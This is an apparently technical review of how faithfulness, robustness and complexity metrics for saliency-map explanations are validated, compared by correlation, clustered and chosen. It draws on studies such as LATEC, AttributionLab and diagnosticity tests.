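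Guo and colleagues train a neural network to produce maps. They start with maps from existing methods, drop near-duplicates and keep only those that pass a threshold on all ten metrics. They train the network to imitate the remaining maps and also to directly maximise the correlation between summed scores and removal effects. On 12 tasks with images, text and tables, it achieved the best overall faithfulness across the ten metrics.

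This result is useful in practice because the trained network needs only one pass to explain an input. As evidence about faithfulness, it has the same weakness as Occlusion's success on Region Perturbation, but more severely. The metrics were used to select the training examples, one of them is almost identical to the training objective, and all ten were then used to evaluate the result. A test on a metric not used in training would be more informative.

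### Is there one property behind the metrics?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves important details open. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a saliency map can be interpreted in several ways. It could mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted features, that those features are enough for the prediction, that the features matter in a certain order, or that removing each one would change the output by a certain amount. Designers of a metric have to choose one of these interpretations before they can test an explanation, and each choice gives a legitimate version of faithfulness.

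One of two competing interpretations is that the metrics measure distinct concepts that share a name. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that their metrics did not measure the same underlying notion of fidelity. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the hidden concepts may be related to necessity and sufficiency, as studied in causality research, and the OR and AND examples fit that suggestion well. Subhash and colleagues add that different mathematical forms of one property may suit different situations.

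On the other reading, the metrics all measure one true quantity, but imperfectly. They then disagree because of measurement errors, and better metrics should converge.

The worked examples suggest that measurement error is not a complete explanation, because the metrics give opposite rankings even without sampling, strange images or noise. But it could easily explain part of the disagreement on real networks, where a classifier's arbitrary response to black dots is an error by anyone's definition. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this, saying that the choice of baseline value may or may not count as measurement error, depending on the setting.

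They argue that the metrics can't be rival estimates of the same quantity, as different thermometers are, because each metric defines a different quantity when written in their framework. This argument is weaker than it looks, because different formulas can still estimate the same thing. A mercury thermometer measures the expansion of a liquid and an electronic one measures resistance, but both estimate temperature. Their argument that a saliency map doesn't specify its own meaning is more convincing, because it explains why there may be no single quantity for the metrics to estimate.

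Their view is also hard to distinguish from the view that the metrics measure several concepts. They argue that all eight metrics share a standard because each evaluates an explanation using the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. But the framework includes only metrics that do this, so the similarity is partly a result of the selection. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation would reject that standard. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of metric they studied.

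On the thermometer reading, the metrics are noisy measures of one quantity, so averaging a method's ranks across them, as Klein and colleagues do in LATEC, should cancel some of the errors. On the other two views, the metrics test different claims, and the average can hide the result of each test. In the OR-and-AND model, the explanation that names $x_1$ ranks first on Sufficiency and second on Comprehensiveness, and the one that names $x_3$ does the reverse. Both have an average rank of 1.5, even though $x_1$ can produce half the output by itself and losing $x_3$ would remove half of it.

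## Does low correlation show different properties or unreliable metrics?

Two metrics can have a low correlation because they measure different properties or because one or both of them measure poorly. Faithfulness metrics still disagree when researchers compare averages over thousands of images, and averaging removes nearly all random noise, so noise is unlikely to be the cause. Averaging does not remove systematic error, which pushes the scores in the same direction on every image. A test on a hand-built network suggests that this error can be large enough to make two metrics of the same property look unrelated.

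### Consistent isn't the same as correct

Reliability is the consistency of a metric's results, and validity is the extent to which the metric measures what it is meant to measure. A metric can be reliable without being valid. For example, a "faithfulness metric" that returned the file size of the saliency map would give the same result every time but wouldn't measure faithfulness. A valid metric, however, has to be reliable, as Tomsett and colleagues point out.

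Hedström and colleagues argue that nobody can check a metric's validity directly, because that would require knowing the true explanations. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed an indirect check. Two tests of anxiety should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either correlates with a test of intelligence (discriminant validity). Ideally the two anxiety tests use different procedures, such as a questionnaire and an interview, since two questionnaires might correlate only because some people tick high numbers whatever the question.

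Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied this check to language-model explanations that use concepts, which are patterns in the network's internal activations, instead of saliency maps. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, they first discarded four measures whose results changed too much on repetition or between subsets of the data. The remaining faithfulness measures correlated at around 0.5 with one another and at 0.0 to 0.3 with measures of readability, the pattern Campbell and Fiske would want. However, measures that altered the network in the same way, or compared its outputs in the same way, agreed more than the others, so some of the 0.5 correlation comes from shared procedure.

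### Do the saliency families pass?

The table applies the same check to saliency metrics, using Kendall's tau across explanation methods. The first three rows come from Stassin and colleagues' study of convolutional networks, and the last from the LATEC image rankings.

| Pair | Correlation with each other | Correlation with other families |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and Complexity | 0.94 to 1.0 | none significant on both ImageNet networks |
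| Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity | 0.88 to 1.0 | none significant on both ImageNet networks |
| Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate | 0.73 and 0.82 on ImageNet, not significant on CIFAR-10 | none significant on both ImageNet networks |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate and Relative Input Stability | 0.03 | −0.46 between Relative Input Stability and complexity |

The robustness metrics do not form a coherent group. Relative Input Stability is more closely related to complexity than to another robustness metric, so a single "robustness" score that includes the two robustness metrics has no clear meaning.

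The two complexity metrics agree closely, as do the two sensitivity metrics, but this is weak evidence of validity because the metrics in each pair are so similar. Sparseness and Complexity both measure how concentrated the same scores are, and the sensitivity metrics take the mean and the maximum of the same kind of change. The agreement between AOPC and Faithfulness Correlation on documents is stronger evidence because their formulas differ more, although both used the same feature groups and baseline values.

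The lack of significant correlations between families is also weaker evidence than it seems that the families measure different properties. The significance threshold was stricter across the whole matrix than within families, so counting significant results exaggerates how much more strongly metrics correlate within families than between them. Comparing the tau values themselves would be fairer.

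### How much correlation does noise allow?

Reliability can be expressed as a number between 0 and 1, the share of the variance in a metric's scores that comes from real differences instead of noise. If the errors of two metrics are unrelated, noise shrinks their correlation in a predictable way:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_X R_Y},$$

where $R_X$ and $R_Y$ are the two reliabilities. The true correlation can't exceed 1, so the observed one can't exceed $\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$. Two metrics with reliabilities of 0.3 therefore can't correlate above 0.3, even if they measure exactly the same property. An observed correlation of 0.24 between them would imply a true correlation of 0.8. (The formula is exact for Pearson correlation and approximate for rank correlations.)

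The measure of reliability must match the type of correlation. Image-level correlation compares scores across images for a fixed explanation method, so the relevant noise is the change in score when an evaluator scores the same map twice. Deletion with black pixels gives the same score both times, so its reliability in this sense is 1, and noise can't explain a low image-level correlation between it and another deterministic metric. Faithfulness Correlation scores vary because the metric draws random subsets of pixels, but the evaluator can reduce that noise by drawing more subsets.

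For method-level correlation, the relevant noise is the variation from image to image in how the methods compare. Suppose lasting differences between methods account for only 5% of the variance in single-image scores, once differences that affect all methods equally have been set aside. Averaging over $N$ images divides the other 95% by $N$, so the reliability of the average is

$$R_N=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95/N}.$$

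| Images averaged | Reliability of the method averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 |

If two metrics both have the reliabilities in the table, those figures are also the highest correlations that noise allows between them. Stassin and colleagues averaged over 2,000 images, so random noise can't explain why many of their faithfulness metrics had low correlations. Noise could have a larger effect in LATEC, which used 50 inputs for each combination of dataset and model.

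Noise still matters when two metrics are highly correlated. If the averages are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.99 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of only about 0.91, so noise could push two metrics that measure exactly the same thing just below the 0.9 threshold for redundancy.

The calculation also depends on how different the methods are. If they are so similar that single-image reliability is 0.001, an average over 2,000 images has a reliability of only 0.67. Comparing ten variants of Grad-CAM therefore requires more images than comparing Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients.

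### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose a network reacts strongly to scattered black dots, whatever they cover. Pixel Flipping will then give good scores to any method that spreads its top pixels across the image. This happens on every image, so adding more images doesn't remove the bias. The bias even makes the metric look more reliable, because the same methods keep ranking highest.

Systematic influences can also create a correlation that has little to do with map quality. When Tomsett and colleagues compared AOPC in the two removal orders across images, the correlation for SHAP was 0.77. Unless they had already flipped the sign of one score, this means SHAP maps that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other, probably because some predictions collapse after almost any damage to the image, so the drop is large in both orders.

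### Does a metric rank the methods the same way on every image?

Tomsett and colleagues measured consistency from image to image with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here each image is treated as a rater that ranks the explanation methods. $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are random. Without ties, it nearly equals the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of images.

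| Metric | Average colour, with edge filter | Random colours, with edge filter | Average colour, real methods only | Random colours, real methods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often treat alpha values below 0.65 as unreliable, and every value here is well below that. Including the fake method, an edge filter, raised alpha in most of these cases because the metrics ranked it more consistently than the real methods.

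The low alphas support Tomsett and colleagues' conclusion that average scores are a poor guide to which method will be most faithful on a new image. But the averages themselves are stable. With the 10,000 images they used, even an alpha of 0.04 gives average ranks a reliability of about 0.998, so a second set of 10,000 similar images would almost certainly produce the same order. The reversal they found between the two removal orders is therefore a real difference between the metrics, at least for that network.

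A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean that a metric is unreliable, because alpha can't separate measurement error from real variation across images in which method works best. If one method is more faithful on photographs of animals and another on photographs of vehicles, a perfect metric would rank them in opposite orders on the two kinds of image. With equal numbers of each, its alpha would be about 0.

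### Metrics with higher alphas

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tried to build more reliable metrics. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two of the class being explained (the targets) and two of other classes. Positive importance counts as a true positive on the targets and a false positive elsewhere. Negative importance counts as a false negative on the targets and a true negative elsewhere. The usual classifier metrics can then be calculated, such as precision, which is the share of positive importance that falls on the targets.

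On ImageNet mosaics, the alphas were 0.49 to 0.85 for ResNet-50 and 0.52 to 0.67 for VGG-11. These are much higher than the values from Tomsett and colleagues, but the two studies used different methods, networks and images. One of the four methods, B-cos, needs a specially trained network and produces very few negative scores. An outlying method like this can raise alpha, as the edge filter did.

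The results on two similar breeds of mountain dog show why consistency should not be treated as accuracy. Fresz and colleagues expected near-random scores because the breeds share most of their features. For ResNet-50, precision had an alpha of 0.24, as expected, but sensitivity, the share of importance on the target photographs that is positive, had an alpha of 0.98.

This is probably because some methods tend to assign positive scores. A method that gives every pixel positive importance gets a perfect sensitivity score on every mosaic, even if it can't tell the dogs apart. The ranking is then extremely consistent because it reflects how often each method assigns negative importance. Fresz and colleagues give a simpler example of a reliable but unhelpful result, in which a method gets perfect scores by marking a single pixel.

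Two of the seven metrics duplicate two others. The false-negative rate is 1 minus sensitivity, and the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity, so each pair has the same alpha in every test.

### Can a metric tell two methods apart?

In the vision-transformer study, Stassin and colleagues measured a metric's discriminative power as the percentage of images on which one method's map scored better than another's. At 50%, the metric can't separate the two methods, and at 100%, the same method always scores better. Both earlier figures are percentages of this kind, 54% for two versions of one method on Faithfulness Correlation and 98% for RISE compared with a method by Chefer and colleagues on Sparseness.

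The contrast is partly unfair because these figures come from different pairs of methods. Two versions of one method should be hard to separate, while RISE maps look quite unlike those of the other method in their pair. Still, Stassin and colleagues report that the faithfulness metrics generally had less discriminative power than the other families of metrics.

Even if one method scores higher on only 54% of images, a metric can still rank the two methods consistently by average score. If the differences between their scores are roughly normal, a 54% win rate corresponds to an average difference of about a tenth of the standard deviation of those differences. Over 2,000 images, that is about 4.5 times the standard error, so a new sample would rarely reverse the ranking unless a few extreme scores dominated the average. The metric is still nearly useless for choosing between the two methods'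 maps of a single image.

High discriminative power is little evidence of a metric's validity. For example, the average brightness of a heatmap would separate some pairs of methods on nearly every image, but it would not measure which map was more faithful.

### What dummy methods can prove

Dummy methods provide a rough check on validity, because an explanation that ignores the model shouldn't score as faithful. Stassin and colleagues, in their study of convolutional networks, worked out how three dummies (noise, an edge filter and a central blob) should rank in each family of metrics.

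| Family | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | the large blob ranks badly | as expected throughout |
| Robustness | the blob ranks best; noise and the edge filter rank badly | as expected for Max- and Avg-Sensitivity, but the Local Lipschitz Estimate put the edge filter among the best |
| Randomisation | the blob and the edge filter rank badly; noise ranks well because it always changes | mostly as expected |
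| Faithfulness | all three rank badly | no metric managed this for every network and dataset |

Stassin and colleagues treat the edge filter's success on the Local Lipschitz Estimate as a flaw in the metric, but this is debatable. If robustness means that the map stays stable under slight noise, the filter may deserve its good score, just as the blob does because it never changes. Neither explains the model, but robustness metrics don't measure whether a map does.

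The faithfulness results are more damaging, although the three dummies aren't equally good evidence. Photographers often center their subject, so a central blob can cover the pixels that the network uses. Edges often matter to image classifiers too. Both maps can therefore be partly right by luck, and a metric that scores them decently on some images isn't necessarily wrong.

On ResNet-50, Pixel Flipping and Selectivity both gave the random map a good rank, which cannot be justified by saying that they measure different properties. A mistake about whether a small or large area is better, like the apparent one in the later study, could explain the result for Pixel Flipping. It is less likely to explain the result for Selectivity, because the later study describes that metric's direction correctly. Removing scattered pixels or patches may also damage the whole image quickly, which would lower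 the model's output even if the removed parts were unimportant.

Failing the test therefore shows that a metric can give a good score for something other than faithfulness. Passing is much weaker evidence that the metric is reliable, because it could rank all three dummies last and still order the real methods at random.

### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, turned the comparison with random maps into a score. Diagnosticity is the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

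$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v).$$

Here $u\succ v$ means explanation $u$ is truly more faithful than $v$, and $u\succ_F v$ means metric $F$ ranks it higher. The true order is unknown, so Chan and colleagues took $u$ from a real explanation method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, and gave each word in $v$ a random score. If $u$ is more faithful with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$.

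The study tested six metrics on three text datasets. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity. Metrics that check whether removing words flips the predicted label did worst. One of these returns only 0 or 1, which puts it at a disadvantage because ties count as failures. Suppose removing the top word flips the label for 20% of real explanations and, independently, for 5% of random ones. The metric then scores the real explanation higher than the random one only 19% of the time, even though real explanations score higher on average.

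Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, got much less encouraging results with four text datasets and every combination of input and explanation method. Average diagnosticity was 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. They also tried "soft" versions of both metrics, which randomly blank out parts of each word's internal representation in proportion to its importance instead of removing whole words. These scored 0.529 and 0.462.

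A coin toss would score 0.5, so the results for the standard versions look very poor. Ties may explain some of this, because the formulas treat any rise in the model's confidence as zero change, and two different explanations can therefore get the same score. A metric that tied on 30% of pairs and guessed on the rest would have a diagnosticity of 0.35. Even so, 0.529 is not a strong result for the best metric, since the test only involved recognising random scores.

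Diagnosticity also has the same weakness as the dummy tests, since it relies on the assumption that real methods beat random ones and doesn't test whether a metric can rank two real methods. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) partly addresses this by editing the model, which gives researchers a better basis for knowing which of two explanations is faithful. The paper applies this to explanations written in words, and a similar test for saliency maps would be valuable.

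### Stress tests without a known answer

Hedström and colleagues take a different approach with MetaQuantus, a framework for testing metrics. It changes the input and the model, which researchers can check, rather than the explanations. A metric's results should barely differ after a small change that leaves the prediction essentially the same (noise resilience), but should differ a lot after a disruptive one, such as randomising the model (adversary reactivity).

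Using both tests is sensible, because a metric that always returned the same number would pass the noise test perfectly. But a metric could pass both without measuring faithfulness. One example is the model's confidence multiplied by the Sparseness of the map. A little noise would hardly change either number, while randomising the network would usually destroy its confidence. Hedström and colleagues say their framework tests reliability, not validity, so a good result justifies investigating a metric further but doesn't show that it measures what its name suggests.

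### A network with known workings

Testing validity requires a model whose important features are known. Training a network on artificial images isn't enough, because the network may not use every feature that was designed to be relevant. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy without using the central objects. An explanation that marked every object would have misdescribed the network, even though it matched the design of the data.

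They therefore set the weights of another network by hand. It receives an image with patches of several colours, counts the pixels of each colour and reports the most common one. A correct explanation gives equal importance to every pixel in the patches and none to the background. They can then score each explanation method against this ground truth and check whether a faithfulness metric ranks the methods in the same order.

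Zhang and colleagues also built a version that imitates how trained networks react to strange images. Unfamiliar colours activate extra channels with random connections, so the output becomes unpredictable when a metric replaces pixels with one of these colours. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric's ranking and the true ranking.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
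|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reacts unpredictably to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

All three metrics got worse, and Insertion lost almost all correlation with the ground truth. The property being measured and the metrics' formulas stayed the same, so the decline comes from measurement error.

The correlations are imprecise because the paper discusses only seven explanation methods, some with several settings. The true ranking depends on the sizes of the importance scores, whereas Insertion and Deletion use only the scores' order, which may lower their correlations even on the well-behaved network. Nobody knows whether trained networks react to unfamiliar pixels as wildly as this one does.

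The results still show that two metrics can correlate weakly even when they measure the same property, if they measure it poorly. If the errors of Insertion and Deletion were unrelated, their correlation with each other would be about 0.42 × 0.61, or 0.26, on the well-behaved network. On the unpredictable one, where both are poor measures, it would be about 0.01, and someone who saw only that number might conclude that the metrics measured different properties.

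Shared errors could cause the opposite mistake. Two metrics that correlate with the true ranking at 0.42 and 0.61 can have any correlation with each other from −0.46 to 0.98. Near the top of that range, they would look redundant even though both would be wrong about many of the methods. On a trained network the true ranking is unknown, and Shanklin and colleagues showed that metrics with different definitions can conflict even without error. Correlation alone therefore can't show whether metrics agree or disagree because of what they measure or because of their errors.

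## How can a small set of metrics be chosen?

Correlation can show that one metric duplicates another, but not that either is worth using. A sensible procedure therefore starts with the purpose of the explanation and uses correlation only to remove duplicates:

1. Decide what people will use the explanation for, and list the metrics that test whether it can do that job.
2. Drop metrics that fail basic checks, such as those that give nearly every map the same score.
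3. Calculate Kendall's tau between the remaining metrics on several datasets and models.
4. Cluster the metrics, using 1 minus tau as the distance between them.
5. Keep one metric per cluster. Choose the one with the best evidence of validity, and use cost to break ties.
6. On a dataset that played no part in the choice, test whether the kept metrics predict the rankings of the dropped ones.

### What the explanation is for

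Shanklin and colleagues use an example from consumer lending to show how much the purpose matters. A US lender that denies someone credit must send a notice stating the "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to pick those reasons when a machine-learning model made the decision. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history. It then names the factors with the largest shares.

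In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, a higher score means a higher risk of default. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency (missed payments) always adds 3 and recent credit inquiries 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. The table shows the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of three possible notices.

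| Reasons named | Total Shapley share (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Credit use and delinquency | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Credit history and credit use | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |

Sufficiency is the right metric if the notice is meant to show which factors alone could account for most of the bad score, and by that metric the Shapley notice is the best. Comprehensiveness fits better if the notice is meant to help applicants improve their score or find mistakes in their records, because correcting credit use and delinquency would lower the score by 7. An applicant whose credit use was misreported would have no reason to check it after reading the Shapley notice.

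Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither factor would get credit in such a ranking. The purpose therefore narrows the choice of metric but doesn't determine it.

The purpose can also guide the choice of baseline value. A denial notice explains why the lender didn't approve the application, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant who only just qualified. One example in the rule's official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo researchers instead illustrate their method with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor, although the method allows either baseline. Image classification rarely offers such guidance,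 because no regulation specifies whether missing pixels should be black or blurred.

### Basic checks

Gevaert and colleagues start with a pilot study of 64 ImageNet images. They discard every metric whose Krippendorff's alpha (its consistency from image to image) is below 0.3. For each remaining metric, they keep the version with the highest alpha. Consistent metrics need fewer images to produce a stable ranking, so this saves computing time.

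The cut-off is a harsh test of quality, because only two of the 12 alphas from the 2019 study by Tomsett and colleagues would pass. It could also discard a good metric, since a low alpha isn't always due to measurement error.

Dropping a metric is safer when the reason it fails is known. Saifullah and colleagues judged two metrics unreliable on documents, the yes-or-no version of Monotonicity and the noisy-baseline version of Infidelity, and both fail for known reasons.

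Some metrics fail a check but are still useful alongside another metric. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026), a benchmark of models that generate, complete and predict tabular data, measures how much performance drops when the pattern of missing values changes. Methods that fill every gap with the same constant can look robust on this measure because they already perform so badly that they can hardly get worse. The benchmark therefore pairs the measure with others and doesn't rank methods by it alone. Max-Sensitivity should also be paired with other metrics, because a method that produces the same map for every input gets a perfect score.

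### Clustering the metrics

If the distance between two metrics is 1 minus tau, metrics that rank the methods identically are 0 apart, unrelated metrics are about 1 apart, and metrics with opposite rankings are 2 apart. Before clustering, either higher or lower scores must be better for all metrics. Otherwise, exact duplicates with opposite signs could be 2 apart, the maximum distance.

Hierarchical clustering starts with each metric in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until no two clusters are within a chosen cut-off distance of each other. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members under single linkage, and between their most distant members under complete linkage.

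Complete linkage is safer than single linkage for choosing which metrics to remove. Suppose metrics A and B disagree on three of 66 pairs of methods, and B and C disagree on three other pairs. Both taus are 0.91, but A and C disagree on all six pairs, so their tau is 0.82. With a cut-off of 0.1 on the distance 1 − tau, single linkage puts all three metrics in one cluster, and an evaluator might keep A as a substitute for C. Complete linkage puts A and C in separate clusters at the same cut-off.

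The cut-off matters too. The table shows complete-linkage clustering of the six robustness metrics in the LATEC benchmark, based on the published overall rankings.

| Cut-off | Images | 3D volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (tau of at least 0.9) | 4 clusters: the three relative stability metrics together, the rest separate | 5 clusters: Local Lipschitz with Max-Sensitivity, the rest separate | 4 clusters: Local Lipschitz with Max-Sensitivity, Relative Input with Relative Representation Stability, the rest separate |
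| 0.2 (tau of at least 0.8) | 3 clusters | 3 clusters | 3 clusters |

With the looser cut-off, the same three clusters appear for every type of data: Local Lipschitz with Max-Sensitivity, the relative stability metrics, and Continuity alone. The stricter cut-off splits them differently for each type of data because several tau values are close to 0.9. An evaluator who tries only one cut-off on one type of data could mistake this instability for a real difference between metrics.

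An alternative called k-medoids fixes the number of clusters in advance and picks from each cluster the metric that is closest, on average, to the others. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same idea to choose a small part of a benchmark that represents the whole. Its average error was 3.3 with k-medoids and 4.1 with k-means, which calculates the centre of each cluster and then takes the nearest real item. But a central metric isn't necessarily valid. If three metrics share a bias and a fourth lacks it, the most central metric will be one of the biased three.

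### Factor analysis and greedy selection

Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden quantities explain the correlations between metrics. With one hidden factor $F$, the standardised score on metric $j$ is

$$z_j=\lambda_jF+e_j,$$

where the loading $\lambda_j$ is the metric's correlation with the factor and $e_j$ is the part specific to that metric. Two metrics then have a correlation of $\lambda_j\lambda_k$, so loadings of 0.95 and 0.95 give about 0.90. An evaluator could keep the metric with the highest loading on each factor.

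Factor analysis needs far more data than these studies have. Each explanation method provides one row, and 12 rows can vary in at most 11 independent directions. At least three of the 14 metrics would therefore be exact weighted sums of the others (plus a constant), even if the metrics were unrelated. In random data of this size, the strongest factor typically seems to explain about a quarter of the variance, although a single metric contributes only 7%. Using thousands of images as rows would provide enough data, but the factors would then describe differences between images, which are little help in choosing a method.

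Greedy selection first picks the metric that can replace the most others, then the one that can replace the most of those remaining, and so on until every dropped metric is close enough to a kept one. It is fast but can keep more metrics than necessary. For example, if six metrics form a line and each is close enough only to its immediate neighbours, keeping the second and fifth is enough, but a greedy search may start with the third and then need three. With only 14 metrics, there is little reason to take this risk, because a computer can check all 16,384 possible subsets.

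Choosing a "representative" subset also requires defining what it should preserve. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) takes two definitions from voting theory. The first requires the subset to represent each alternative (here, each explanation method) well enough at every cut-off in the ranking. The second, positional proportionality, limits how far the subset can over- or under-represent any alternative. For example, a method that ranks in the top three on half of the original metrics should rank in the top three on about half of the metrics in the subset.

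Positional proportionality suits someone who trusts the original collection of metrics, but it corrects poorly for redundancy because it preserves the influence of duplicates. If 15 of 20 metrics are variants of Deletion, a proportional subset will still give Deletion about three quarters of the weight.

### What a dozen methods can support

Twelve methods are enough to identify near-duplicate metrics when there is also a mathematical reason to expect them, as with Sparseness and Complexity, but too few to determine the number of clusters or to distinguish a tau of 0.85 from one of 0.92.

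One useful check is to repeat the clustering 12 times, leaving out a different method each time. A stricter version leaves out a whole group, such as all the class-activation methods, because the metrics might agree only about the differences between groups.

Searching for duplicates also exaggerates their agreement. Fourteen metrics form 91 pairs, and some of the highest observed taus tend to be high partly by luck, so the procedure ends with a test on a dataset that wasn't used to choose the metrics.

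A high correlation isn't enough to justify combining metrics either. In *One Table, Many Queries*, five metrics for the quality of generated tables correlated at 0.82 to 0.99, and eight of their ten pairs met its criterion for redundancy. The benchmark still combines metrics only if they estimate the same quantity. Most of its other metrics were harder to reduce. For example, ten metrics for filling in missing values formed eight clusters. Its review found four metrics for generated tables that were exact rewrites of others, and only five more that could reasonably be dropped.

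### Why duplicates distort an average

Papers often average several metrics into one score for a property. If two of the metrics are duplicates, whatever they measure counts twice. Averaging Max-Sensitivity, Avg-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate gives sensitivity two thirds of the weight, as these invented ranks show:

| Method | Max-Sensitivity | Avg-Sensitivity | Local Lipschitz | Average of all three | Average without Avg-Sensitivity |
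|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 | 2 |

Method A wins only because its best result appears twice.

The effective number of metrics measures how much redundancy a collection contains. If $k$ standardised metrics have an average correlation of $r$, the variance of their average is $(1+(k-1)r)/k$. Independent metrics with the same variance would number

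$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Three metrics with an average correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.07 independent metrics, and six with an average correlation of 0.2 count as 3. Adding more metrics soon adds little, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the average correlation. At an average correlation of 0.2, even a hundred metrics count as fewer than five.

The six LATEC robustness metrics are a real example. Their image rankings have an average Spearman correlation of about 0.20, so they count as roughly three uncorrelated metrics. The match with the number of clusters is partly a coincidence. Three unrelated clusters of two, three and one identical metrics would count as only 2.6, but negative correlations between the real clusters raise the figure.

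A high effective number of metrics is not evidence that the metrics are valid. The formula measures only redundancy, so six random number generators would count as six metrics.

LATEC's mean robustness rank gives the relative stability metrics half the weight and Continuity a sixth. The table shows the effect of averaging within each cluster first, so that every cluster counts equally.

| Method (images) | Position by mean of six ranks | Position with equal weight per cluster |
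|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | joint 3 | 2 |
| Raw attention | joint 3 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 10 | 7 |
| LRP attention | 8 | 12 |

Expected Gradients stays first, so its lead doesn't depend on the duplicates. Raw attention does well in the original ranking largely because it is second on three nearly identical metrics. But equal weights are also a problem because Continuity now determines a third of the result, and a metric can be alone in its cluster because it measures nothing useful rather than something distinctive.

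### Applying the procedure to published results

The 14 metrics that Stassin and colleagues tested on convolutional networks allow a fairly complete trial of the procedure.

| Family | Metrics tested | Removed as redundant | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 3 | Complexity or Sparseness | 2 |
| Robustness | 3 | Avg-Sensitivity or Max-Sensitivity | 2 |
| Randomisation | 2 | none | 2 |
| Faithfulness | 6 | none | 6 |

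Removing metrics based on correlation alone reduces the set only from 14 to 12. Sparseness is the safer choice within its pair because it doesn't depend on how the code scales the map, and Max-Sensitivity is better for detecting rare, large changes.

Stassin and colleagues would also drop the Local Lipschitz Estimate because of its dummy-method result. Even if the noise setting caused that result, there is little reason to keep the metric, since it should nearly duplicate Max-Sensitivity once both use the same noise.

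The CIFAR-10 results can serve as a held-out test for pairs chosen on ImageNet. Sparseness and Complexity meet the threshold again, while the two sensitivity metrics fall just short of it. A looser threshold of 0.7 would also have merged Faithfulness Correlation with the Faithfulness Estimate on ImageNet, but that pair would have failed the test on CIFAR-10.

Correlation therefore doesn't justify dropping any of the six faithfulness metrics. Someone who wants a smaller set has to choose by purpose and by each metric's known weaknesses. For a general comparison of methods on photographs, one reasonable choice is Selectivity, which tests the order of the importance scores, plus Faithfulness Correlation, which tests their relative sizes. Selectivity was the metric least affected by the baseline value. Neither of the two metrics passed every dummy test, so good scores on both are still limited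 evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Computing cost

In their vision-transformer study, Stassin and colleagues measured how long each metric took per image on a consumer graphics card:

| Metric | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity Correlation | 14.54 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation | 2.63 |
| Selectivity | 1.69 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1.47 |
| Pixel Flipping | 1.46 |
| Monotonicity | 1.43 |
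| Max-Sensitivity | 0.60 |
| Avg-Sensitivity | 0.59 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.58 |
| Sparseness | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 0.14 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.09 |
| Random Logit | 0.04 |
| Effective Complexity | 0.01 |

Running all 14 metrics takes about 25.5 seconds per image, and Monotonicity Correlation accounts for 57% of that. On 2,000 images, it needs about eight hours for each explanation method, compared with three minutes for Faithfulness Correlation. Sparseness, Max-Sensitivity, Selectivity and Faithfulness Correlation together take 2.6 seconds per image. Running the two faithfulness metrics with four baseline values each would raise this to about eight seconds, less than a third of the time for all 14.

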